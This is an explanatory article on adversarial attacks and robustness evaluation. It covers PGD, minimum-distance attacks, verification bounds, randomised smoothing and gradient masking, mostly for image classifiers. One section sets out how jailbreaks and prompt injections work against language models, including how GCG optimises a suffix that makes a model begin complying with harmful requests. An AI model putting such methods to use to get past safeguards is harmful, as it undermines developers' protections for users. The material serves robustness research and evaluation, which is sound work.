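# Reading adversarial attack results as evidence of a model's robustness

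## What does an adversarial attack on a trained model do, and what does it report back?

An adversarial attack is a search for an input that makes a trained machine-learning model do something it should not, such as label a picture of a dog as an ostrich, pass a malicious file as harmless, or answer a request that its developer meant it to refuse. Researchers run such attacks mainly to measure robustness, which is how well a model keeps behaving correctly while someone tries to make it fail. Ordinary testing is a poor substitute because it doesn't search for failures and can easily miss rare ones. A system that fails one time in a billion will look perfect in almost any test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure.

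### Models, losses and small changes

A trained model is a function, f, with many adjustable values called parameters. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, x, and returns a score for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm compares the model's outputs with known correct answers, y, and computes a loss, a number that is small when the output fits the answer and large when it does not. The algorithm adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

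An adversarial attack keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the input to increase the loss, whereas training changes the parameters to reduce it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this kind of attack evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the parameters before the model goes into use.

The modern form of the method dates from 2013. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for images altered by barely visible amounts. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), also first published in 2013, used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

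People were surprised that such small changes could make a classifier fail. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of handwritten digit classifiers to 0% with changes whose typical size was about 0.06 per pixel. When they instead added random noise about sixteen times as large, the digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The damage therefore comes from the direction of the change rather than its size.

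*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why tiny changes to an input can change a model's answer. Much of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m, and each input moves by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction pushes the sum towards a wrong answer, the sum moves by ε × m × n. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, so with an average weight size of 0.1, shifting every number by one brightness level out of 255 moves the sum by about 1.2. Together, these shifts can be enough to change the answer, even though each has a negligible effect alone. Random noise does not have this effect because its ups and downs mostly cancel.

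A whole network is not linear, so this is an approximation, but it is good enough that a single-step attack built on it made a digit classifier misread 89.4% of the altered images. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which still leaves the digits easy for people to read.

### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model states assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and effort. Carlini and colleagues list goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds computational effort because real attacks take resources.

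An attacker may aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Someone attacking a malware detector usually wants only one kind of error, a malicious program classified as benign.

The perturbation set is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. For images, researchers usually define it by a distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three common choices: L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. They note that none of these matches human perception perfectly. A typical limit is an L∞ change of at most 8/255, or eight brightness levels. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to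 change its answer. Other kinds of input have different limits. For example, Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker can feasibly add content to a malicious PDF but not remove it.

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the system. One with grey-box access knows some of it, such as the architecture but not the parameters, and one with black-box access can do little more than send inputs and read outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores or only its final output. Evaluators tend to assume white-box access even when real attackers would have less. This follows a principle from cryptography, where a design counts as secure only if it would stay secure with everything public except a replaceable key.

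Effort covers computing time, the number of queries to the model and human labour. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attacker a large budget to find out whether a defence works at all, not how long it delays an attacker.

Leaving any of this unstated makes a result hard to use. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness either cannot be proved wrong or is trivially wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that success rates from different threat models or objectives are not directly comparable. The rate at which a planted trigger produces the attacker's chosen action measures a different risk from the drop in performance caused by a printed patch.

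### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Once the threat model is fixed, the attack becomes an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, S the set of perturbations the threat model permits, and L the loss. The attacker looks for the perturbation in S that makes the loss highest. A targeted attacker instead tries to lower the loss measured against the label they want the model to predict.

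Schwinn and colleagues note that solving this exactly is NP-hard in most practical cases, so no known method does it in reasonable time for every large model. Attacks therefore approximate the solution. The standard method for images is projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss by descending its negative. For an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and may each change by at most ε, PGD works as follows.

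1. Start from the original image, or from a random point inside the permitted range around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is one number per pixel value; its sign gives the direction of change that raises the loss, and its size gives how steeply. A single backward pass through the network yields all of them.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount, α, in the direction of its sign.
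4. Project the result back into the permitted set: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original returns to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 returns to that edge.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a preset number of rounds or when the loss has stopped rising.

Suppose a pixel has value 0.500, with a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) and a step of 2/255 (about 0.008). If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 0.508, 0.516, 0.524 and 0.531. A fifth step would bring it to 0.539, but the projection returns it to 0.531, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

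The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the same procedure with a single step of size ε. The algorithm of Biggio and colleagues also uses a start, gradient, step, projection and stopping rule, but adds a term that pulls the search towards files resembling known benign ones. They added this term because they found that plain descent could reach regions with no training data, where the detector's score meant little.

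An attack that increases the loss step by step from one starting point may stop at a poor local maximum, so evaluators run it from many. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss levelled off quickly in each run, and the final values were similar even though the end points were far apart. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but conceded that isolated higher maxima could exist which such a search would never reach.

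### What comes back

When the search stops, it returns a perturbation, an objective value and a verdict.

The perturbation δ is the most concrete of these, because anyone with the model can add δ to x, check that the change is within the permitted set, and see what the model outputs.

The objective value is the final value of the loss, or of whatever other quantity the attack was optimizing. Many attacks use the margin instead of the loss. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. The loss can rise a lot without changing the predicted label, so a high final loss doesn't necessarily mean the attack succeeded.

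For each input, the result is a yes or no, depending on whether the model's answer changed in the way the goal required. Over a whole test set these results become a rate, whose value depends on how it is defined. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right before any attack, and an attack flips 400 of those. Robust accuracy, the share still correct under attack, is 40%. The attack success rate is 50% if the evaluator counts only images that the model got right at first, and 60% if every wrong answer counts. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on this point. Mądry and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on a set of small colour photographs, for networks that they had trained to resist PGD.

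Some attacks return a fourth item, the smallest change that worked. Carlini and Wagner's is the best known. Instead of fixing ε and asking whether the attack succeeds, it fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest δ that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and g is a function that is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the attacker's chosen label. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and getting that label. If c is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the optimisation, 20 times in the original experiments, to approximate the smallest c that works. Finally, it rounds every pixel to a whole brightness level, as a real image file requires.

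The attack returns the smallest distance its search found, so the true minimum may be smaller but cannot be larger. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of g on the same images and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. They also reported success rates, which readers need to interpret the average distances because those averages leave out failures. When they aimed at the hardest target label for each digit, one version of g had an average distance of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of the images, while another averaged 6.03 and succeeded on 100%. The lower average therefore does not show that the first version was the stronger attack.

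### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the attacker's problem can be solved by hand. Suppose the model multiplies three input features by the weights 2, −1 and 3, adds the products and a constant, and answers "yes" when the total is above zero. For some input, the correct answer is "yes" and the total is 0.9. Because there are only two possible answers, this total serves as the margin. The attacker may change each feature by at most ε.

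A change of (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) to the features moves the margin by 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 3δ₃. To lower the margin as much as possible, the attacker lowers the two features with positive weights and raises the one with the negative weight, each by the full ε. This change, (−ε, +ε, −ε), lowers the margin by 2ε + ε + 3ε = 6ε, where 6 is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.9 − 6ε.

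| Limit ε on each feature | Worst-case margin | Model's answer under the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | correct |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | correct |
| 0.15 | 0 | exactly on the boundary |
| 0.20 | −0.3 | wrong |

An attack with ε = 0.1 returns the perturbation (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), an objective value of 0.3 and the verdict "failed". A minimum-distance attack returns a distance of 0.15, and any ε above that is large enough for an attack to succeed.

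PGD finds the same answer. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, which are the same at every point, so the search never changes direction. With ε = 0.1 and steps of 0.04, the margin falls from 0.9 to 0.66, then to 0.42, and then to 0.3, because the projection cuts the third step short. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that their one-step attack is exact for models of this kind.

The example also shows why random changes are weak tests. At ε = 0.2, there are eight ways to move all three features by the full amount, up or down, and only one makes the model fail. With thousands of features, there are far too many combinations for random sampling to find the worst one.

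The attack's failure at ε = 0.1 is conclusive because no better perturbation exists within that limit. In a neural network, the gradient changes from one input to another, so a failed search does not rule out a successful perturbation.

### What changes with language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns probabilities for the next one. Repeating this many times produces a reply. The scheme above still applies, but nearly every symbol in it must be redefined.

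There is no longer a correct label y for the attacker to move the model away from, so the attacker's goal needs a separate definition. The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model will process, such as an email or a web page, so that the system does something the user never asked for. Nasr and colleagues connect jailbreaks mostly with publicly harmful content, and prompt injections with harm to particular users, such as leaked private data, deleted files or unauthorised emails. NIST uses the names "direct prompting" and "indirect prompt injection" for much the same division. The threat models also differ, because a jailbreaker writes the whole request, whereas an injector controls only the planted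 passage and may not know what the user will ask. Success is often easier to establish for an injection, for example by checking whether an email was sent.

In attacks on language models, the perturbation is usually an added string of text rather than a small adjustment to the existing text, and it has no natural size limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Position*. Attacks on images limit the size of the change because the right answer depends on the image, and a large enough change would alter the right answer too. But a developer who wants a model never to give out certain instructions wants that to hold for every input. Almost all jailbreak research therefore lets the attacker write anything, and it has no agreed equivalent of the smallest successful change, which is very informative for images.

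Text is also discrete. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't move a word 1% closer to another word, so PGD's small steps can't be applied directly to words. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that works around this, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and optimises a string added after it. In each round, it uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens at each position in the string would lower the loss most. Because these estimates are rough, GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps, measures the actual loss for each, and keeps the best one for the next round.

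The loss is a surrogate objective, a measurable stand-in for the attacker's real goal. Nobody can write down a formula for "harmful reply", so Zou and colleagues chose a target opening in which the model agrees to the request, and searched for the string that made this opening most probable. They expected that a model that had begun by agreeing would carry on. The wording of the target matters, because aiming only at the first word of agreement risked finding strings that overrode the original request, so that the model agreed to something else. The team therefore made the target repeat the request. On the open model Vicuna, the method produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours in their test.

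According to Nasr and colleagues, the original search procedure takes 500 rounds of 512 model queries, about 256,000 in all, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. In 2025, they still considered gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and generally preferred methods that work on the text directly: a second language model that proposes attacks and learns from their scores, an evolutionary search over prompts, or human attackers.

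Any attack on a language model returns a string, usually a score, and a verdict on whether the attack succeeded. Checking success against a classifier only requires comparing two labels, but for a jailbreak, a person or program must decide whether the model's reply counts as harmful. Researchers first searched the reply for set phrases and later mostly used another language model as the judge, so that model's errors can make the verdict wrong. Schwinn and colleagues note that some replies are hard to judge, such as one that agrees to help but gets everything wrong, and that even human raters may disagree about them.

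## What does a successful attack prove, and what does a failed one?

A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness within the stated threat model. The perturbation is the evidence, so one found by a lucky guess proves as much as one found by a long optimisation. A failed attack proves only that this search, with these settings and this budget, found nothing. That was conclusive for the linear classifier, but it is not for a neural network.

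Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, analyse what success and failure prove for attacks that paraphrase a sentence to change a sentiment classifier's verdict. One paraphrase that keeps the meaning and flips the verdict proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that sentence. If no candidate flips it, the result covers only the candidates the attacker tried. A failure would amount to a proof of robustness only if every permitted change lay close to one of those candidates. If that distance is at most a tenth of the attacker's budget, a failure rules out successful changes up to 80% of the budget, at least in a linear approximation of the model. But the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of independent directions of change. At that spacing, ten directions require something like ten billion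 candidates, and one of the paper's own models of a sentence's surroundings has 32 directions.

In software verification, a method is sound if everything it certifies as safe is safe, and complete if it certifies everything that is safe. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that an attack search can serve as a crude verifier that labels a model robust whenever it finds no successful attack. Such a verifier is complete, because it never rejects a robust model, but it is not sound, because it may accept a weak one.

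Reported successes need checking too. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a yearly contest between verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that no permitted change alters a network's answer. When one program claims a proof and another claims a counterexample, the organisers accept the counterexample only if it works on a reference copy of the network. In 2026 they stopped allowing any numerical tolerance on the permitted set. With a tolerance, one program could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample just outside the permitted set. Likewise, a perturbation in an attack paper that falls just outside the limit is evidence only about a larger limit.

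### Bounds from both sides

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right under every perturbation in the permitted set. Nobody can try every perturbation, so evaluators approach the number from two directions. An attack strikes out the inputs it breaks and leaves the rest, including any whose weakness it missed, so the accuracy it reports can only be too high. A certificate counts only the inputs for which a proof exists, so certified accuracy can only be too low:

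certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a model misclassifies 400 of 1,000 images, either before or during the attack, and a verifier proves 450 safe. The model's true robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%. Each of the other 150 images either has an adversarial perturbation that the attack missed or is safe but too hard for the verifier to prove, and we can't tell from the two percentages how many are of each kind. A better attack would lower the upper bound and a better verifier would raise the lower bound, with no change to the model.

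An evaluator who has run several attacks can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy without running more. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a model classifies every image correctly at first, and two attacks each break 20% of them, with no overlap. Each attack alone gives a bound of 80%, but together they give 60%.

### Certificates from bound propagation

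A verifier needs the smallest margin that any permitted change can produce. The exact minimum is usually out of reach, so most verifiers first compute a number that cannot exceed it. If that number is above zero, so is the true minimum, and the answer is safe. The simplest version is interval bound propagation:

1. Replace each input value with the range the threat model allows. With a limit of 8/255, a pixel at 0.500 becomes the range 0.469 to 0.531.
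2. Compute the range of values that each unit in the next layer can take, given the ranges of its inputs.
3. Repeat for every layer up to the output scores.
4. Compare the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of each other class. If the correct class still wins, no permitted change alters the answer.

The ranges are valid but loose, because the method assumes that all units can reach their extremes together. Suppose a toy network has one input, x, which the attacker may set anywhere from −1 to 1, and a margin of 1.5 − max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0). The function max(·, 0) is a ReLU, the most common non-linear unit in verified networks. Each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 on the margin, which is too low to certify the network. Reaching that value would require x to be 1 and −1 at once, and the true minimum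 is 0.5.

Tighter methods bound each ReLU above and below with straight lines. This gives the whole network a linear lower bound, whose minimum over the permitted set can be computed with a formula, as it was for the linear classifier. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that α-CROWN, a widely used method, also adjusts the slopes of these lines to make the bound as high as possible.

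If the bound is still below zero, the verifier can branch by splitting the permitted set into pieces, computing a bound on each, and taking the lowest as the bound for the whole set. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this procedure for input regions. In the toy network, one split at x = 0 is enough. On each half, one ReLU is fixed at 0 and the other still ranges from 0 to 1, so the lowest margin on both halves is 0.5, which is enough for a certificate. Large networks have too many inputs to split this way, so verifiers often split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the process as repeating until it reaches an answer or runs out of time. If time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown" and the input stays in the gap between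 the bounds.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially, which limits the size of the models verifiers can handle. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its questions concerned changes to a single pixel. Its vision transformers had only two or three layers. The text benchmark used classifiers much simpler than a language model that writes replies. They had one hidden layer of 128 units and sorted numerical summaries of sentences into two classes.

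### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It builds a new classifier out of the old one by majority vote:

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy. The class with the most votes, A, is the smoothed classifier's answer.
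3. From the count, compute p_A, a cautious lower estimate of the share of all possible noisy copies that would vote for A.
4. If p_A is above one half, the smoothed answer stays the same for every change whose L2 size is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p_A = 0.9 and 0.13 when p_A = 0.6.

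The formula comes from working out how many votes A could lose when the input shifts. Moving the input by R moves every noisy copy by R. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that vote for A from the rest, and the attacker moves the input straight towards the boundary. A's share of the votes then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ), where Φ is the reverse conversion. The share reaches one half when R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), earlier researchers had obtained valid but smaller radii, and Cohen and colleagues derived the first provably optimal one in 2019.

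The method works with almost any classifier, but the guarantee covers only the smoothed version, so an operator who wants it must also run the vote in deployment. The guarantee is also statistical. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Raising σ enlarges the radius but makes the copies harder to classify. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 photographs, with up to 100,000 samples each, takes more than 1,500 hours of GPU time.

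### How wide the gap is in practice

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both bounds on the same networks. They trained a "teacher" network on attacked images, then trained a "student" to imitate it while keeping the student's interval bounds tight. Chiu and colleagues measured both bounds on other networks under L2 changes. All four rows below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

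| Network and limit | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, student, L∞ 2/255 | 68.38% | 65.20% | 3.18 points |
| Melis and colleagues, student, L∞ 8/255 | 36.46% | 35.60% | 0.86 points |
| Melis and colleagues, teacher, L∞ 2/255 | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72 points |
| Chiu and colleagues, network trained on attacked images, L2 32/255 | 63.5% | 49% | 14.5 points |

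For the student at 2/255, the two methods together place the true robust accuracy within a range of about three points. The teacher does better under attack but has almost no certified accuracy. The zero comes from ten images, none of which the verifier could prove safe in 1,000 seconds. This doesn't show that the teacher is weak, because a verifier can fail to prove a robust network safe, just as an attack can fail to break a vulnerable one. For the fourth network, changing only the verification method raised certified accuracy from 0.5% with α-CROWN alone to 12.5% with an older method that used branching. The new method of Chiu and colleagues gave 39.5% without branching and 49% with it.

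Undecided inputs can also make it impossible to tell which of two models is more robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks trained for certification at 2/255. The narrower network has 66.04% certified accuracy, with 6.58% of images timing out. The wider one has 60.28%, with 14.33% timing out. True robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so either could be more robust despite the gap of nearly six points in certified accuracy.

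Choosing a model by its certificate means accepting a lower accuracy figure. At 8/255 on the same photographs, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists networks with up to 64% accuracy under a standard set of attacks, while the best certified figure that Melis and colleagues report is about 40%, from a specialised architecture. A new attack may lower the 64% figure, but no attack within the limit can lower the certified one.

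### What a certificate leaves open

The central point of the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of answer, even when the answer is wrong. A classifier that always gives the same class would be certified on every input. More seriously, an attacker may have altered the input before it arrived, in which case the certified radius is a distance from the attacker's version back to the correct class. The certificate can't be used to tell whether this has happened.

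They add that a guarantee in one norm gives little protection in another. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L∞ radius of only 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, which is just over two brightness levels, compared with the usual limit of eight. The guarantee usually doesn't cover rotating or shifting the image. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, and that the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other precautions.

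The reply is that a certificate is still the only positive proof of robustness available. Within its radius it holds for any perturbation from any source, as *RRISE* stresses, whereas a defence that has survived attacks may fail against the next one. Cullen and colleagues grant that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but they worry about how people will interpret it.

Both positions hold up, but for different uses. The objection about altered inputs is strong against a single certificate issued while a system is running, when nobody knows the correct answer. It is much weaker against certified accuracy on a test set, where the evaluator knows the labels and counts only correct answers. If attackers must start from inputs like those in the test set and stay within the limit, they can expect wrong answers from the student network on at most about 35% of inputs at 2/255, whatever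 method they use. The objection about other norms holds in both settings.

A proof of robustness may also not hold for the network as it runs on a computer because, as Szász and colleagues point out, verifiers reason with exact arithmetic while computers round. In double precision with downward rounding, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. They built networks that change their behaviour depending on the order or precision of the sums, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. The attack requires someone to tamper with the network beforehand, so it matters most to people who obtain models from others.

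Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of thirteen programs returned at least one verdict that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner had one such verdict, and a new, unfinished program had 955. To catch false proofs, the organisers include problems in which they have hidden counterexamples that projected gradient descent rarely finds.

### How far a failed attack should move a reader

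Most models in use have no certificate, so readers usually have to make do with failed attacks. How much a failure is worth depends on how often the attack would have succeeded if the defence were weak. Statisticians call this its power. A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose a reader gives a new defence a 20% chance of being robust, and assume that no attack beats a robust defence. After one failed attack, Bayes' rule gives

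chance of robustness = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × (1 − power))

Suppose a defence has a 20% chance of being robust, and attacks always fail on robust defences. If an attack that breaks 95% of weak defences fails on this one, the chance that the defence is robust rises to 0.20/0.24, or about 83%. If the attack breaks only 30% of weak defences, its failure raises the chance to 0.20/0.76, or about 26%, because it fails on most weak defences anyway. These numbers are illustrative, and real defences are not simply robust or weak.

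Many failed attacks are strong evidence of robustness only if the attacks are different enough. If ten independent attacks, each with a 30% chance of breaking a non-robust model, all failed, a reader who was initially 20% confident that the model is robust would become about 90% confident. If the ten were variants of one attack and all failed because of the same obstacle, the reader's confidence would rise only to about 26%.

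Evaluators rarely know an attack's power against the defence they are testing. Power depends on both the attack and the defence, so a high success rate against earlier defences may not carry over to a new one with a different design. Measuring it properly would take a collection of similar defences already known to be weak, which usually doesn't exist for a new design. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) offer a partial substitute, which is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. They keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last, then train a new last layer to separate slightly altered copies of an image from copies at the edge of the permitted set. The modified model classifies the copies at the edge differently from the original image, so a successful perturbation is guaranteed to exist.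 They then run the original attack on the modified model, along with a purely random search to see how hard the planted weakness is to find.

The original attacks failed this test for eleven of thirteen published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Failing the test is strong evidence that an attack is too weak to trust, but passing is less informative because a real weakness may be harder to find than a planted one.

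An upper bound on robustness can fall a long way when the attack improves, as happened with graph neural networks. These models classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and an attacker tries to mislead them by adding or removing links. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and picked seven, covering the main types, before running any experiments. Earlier evaluations had almost always computed the altered links against an undefended model and then reused them on the defended one. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, after first retuning the defences to avoid dismissing any unfairly.

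Under the new attacks, measured robustness fell by 40% on average, where robustness is the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changed links. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary undefended network. The defence that did worst filters the graph through a simplified copy of itself. Older attacks had used up their allowed changes on links that the filter removed. The new attack favoured links that would survive the filter, and changing 2% of the links cut accuracy on one citation graph to below 24%. A first working attack took about three days for that defence and about half an hour for another.

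Mujkanovic and colleagues also collected all the altered graphs as a quick test for future defences, which again shows why a test's power is hard to know. If someone reinvented the filtering defence and tried it on the graphs made for the other models, it would pass part of the test, although an attack designed for it breaks it completely. They describe their own, lower figures as upper bounds on robustness too.

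## Did the model resist, or did the optimiser fail?

When an attack finds no adversarial example, either the model is robust or the search was too weak, and researchers have often confused the two in published evaluations. Zimmermann and colleagues re-examined an image classifier whose designers had reported 60% robust accuracy. After they corrected a mistake in the evaluation code and ran the attack for longer, robust accuracy was at most 1%.

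The best-known cause of such errors is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though perturbations that break the model still exist. Designers often cause this unintentionally.

### How a search fails on a weak model

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can fail because it takes too few steps. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated a defence that combines several networks. Its designers had measured 48% robust accuracy with 10 steps of PGD. With 100 steps, robust accuracy was 0%.

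An attack can also fail because its steps are too small to reach the weak spot, or so large that they jump back and forth over it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared seven fixed step sizes on well-known robust models. In each case the loss levelled off below the value reached by an attack with a shrinking step size.

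Some models contain parts that have no usable gradient. A defence may compress each image as a JPEG before classifying it, and the rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Other defences add random noise or transformations, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. If a defence processes the input many times in a row, the gradient can shrink towards zero or grow extremely large as it passes back through the steps.

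The attack code can also be at fault. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last point of the search instead of the best one. An attack could therefore find a working perturbation, move past it and be counted as a failure. In one evaluation, this happened on 33% of the images.

### A saturated classifier

The choice of loss can stop an attack completely, and the linear classifier with weights 2, −1 and 3 shows how. For one input, its total was 0.9, the correct answer was "yes", and the smallest change that broke it was 0.15 on each feature. Multiplying the classifier's output by 1,000 raises that total to 900 but doesn't change the sign of the total for any input, so the new classifier gives the same answers as the old one and is exactly as robust.

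The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. With two classes and the correct answer "yes", it equals log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the total. Its gradient with respect to a feature with weight w is

−w / (1 + e^s)

For the original classifier, s is 0.9 and 1/(1 + e^s) is about 0.289. The gradient is (−0.58, +0.29, −0.87), so PGD lowers the first and third features and raises the second, which is the best possible attack.

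For the scaled classifier, s is 900 and 1/(1 + e^s) is about 10⁻³⁹¹. The smallest positive number in double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the computer stores the result as zero (underflow), and the gradient is (0, 0, 0). PGD moves each feature according to the sign of its gradient, so a zero gradient leaves the input unchanged. The attack returns the original input with a loss of zero and reports failure, whatever the limit ε and the number of steps. But the worst-case margin is 900 − 6,000ε, which still reaches zero at ε = 0.15.

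A random starting point helps only some of the time. At ε = 0.2, the total at a permitted point lies between −300 and 2,100. About a third of the points have a total below 710, where the gradient is tiny but not stored as zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it can still break the model from those points. From the rest, the gradient is stored as zero and PGD never moves. A single random start therefore fails about two times in three, while at least one of ten starts would almost certainly succeed.

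The simplest repair is to attack the margin directly, since its gradient is the weights times 1,000. This works in the example, but Croce and Hein point out that a margin still depends on the scale of the outputs, so an extreme enough scale could cause the same problem. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loss that divides the class scores by the gap between the two highest before computing cross-entropy. The attack recalculates the gap at every step but treats it as a constant when taking the gradient.

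In the example the gap is 900, so the rescaled total is 1. The gradient becomes (−0.60, +0.30, −0.90), and its signs are right again. With ε = 0.2 and steps of 0.04, the margin falls from 900 to 660, 420, 180 and −60, and the attack succeeds on the fourth step. With ε = 0.1 the margin stops at 300 and the attack correctly fails. Yu and colleagues also derive the best multiplier for the rescaled scores. For two classes their formula gives about 1.28 instead of 1, which makes little difference here.

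Croce and Hein's own solution, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 9, 6 and 3, where the first class is correct, the loss is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged. The formula needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on the two-class example.

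Real networks can have the same problem without any deliberate scaling. In single precision, which is common for neural networks, the probability of the correct class may round to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. Yu and colleagues attacked a published network that classifies 81.30% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its robust accuracy was 79.12% under PGD with cross-entropy, but about 40% with either the margin or the rescaled loss. For every other network they tested, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by less than four percentage points. A poor loss therefore usually causes a small error, but occasionally a very large one.

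### The defences of 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no certificate. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, within the threat model that each defence's paper had set.

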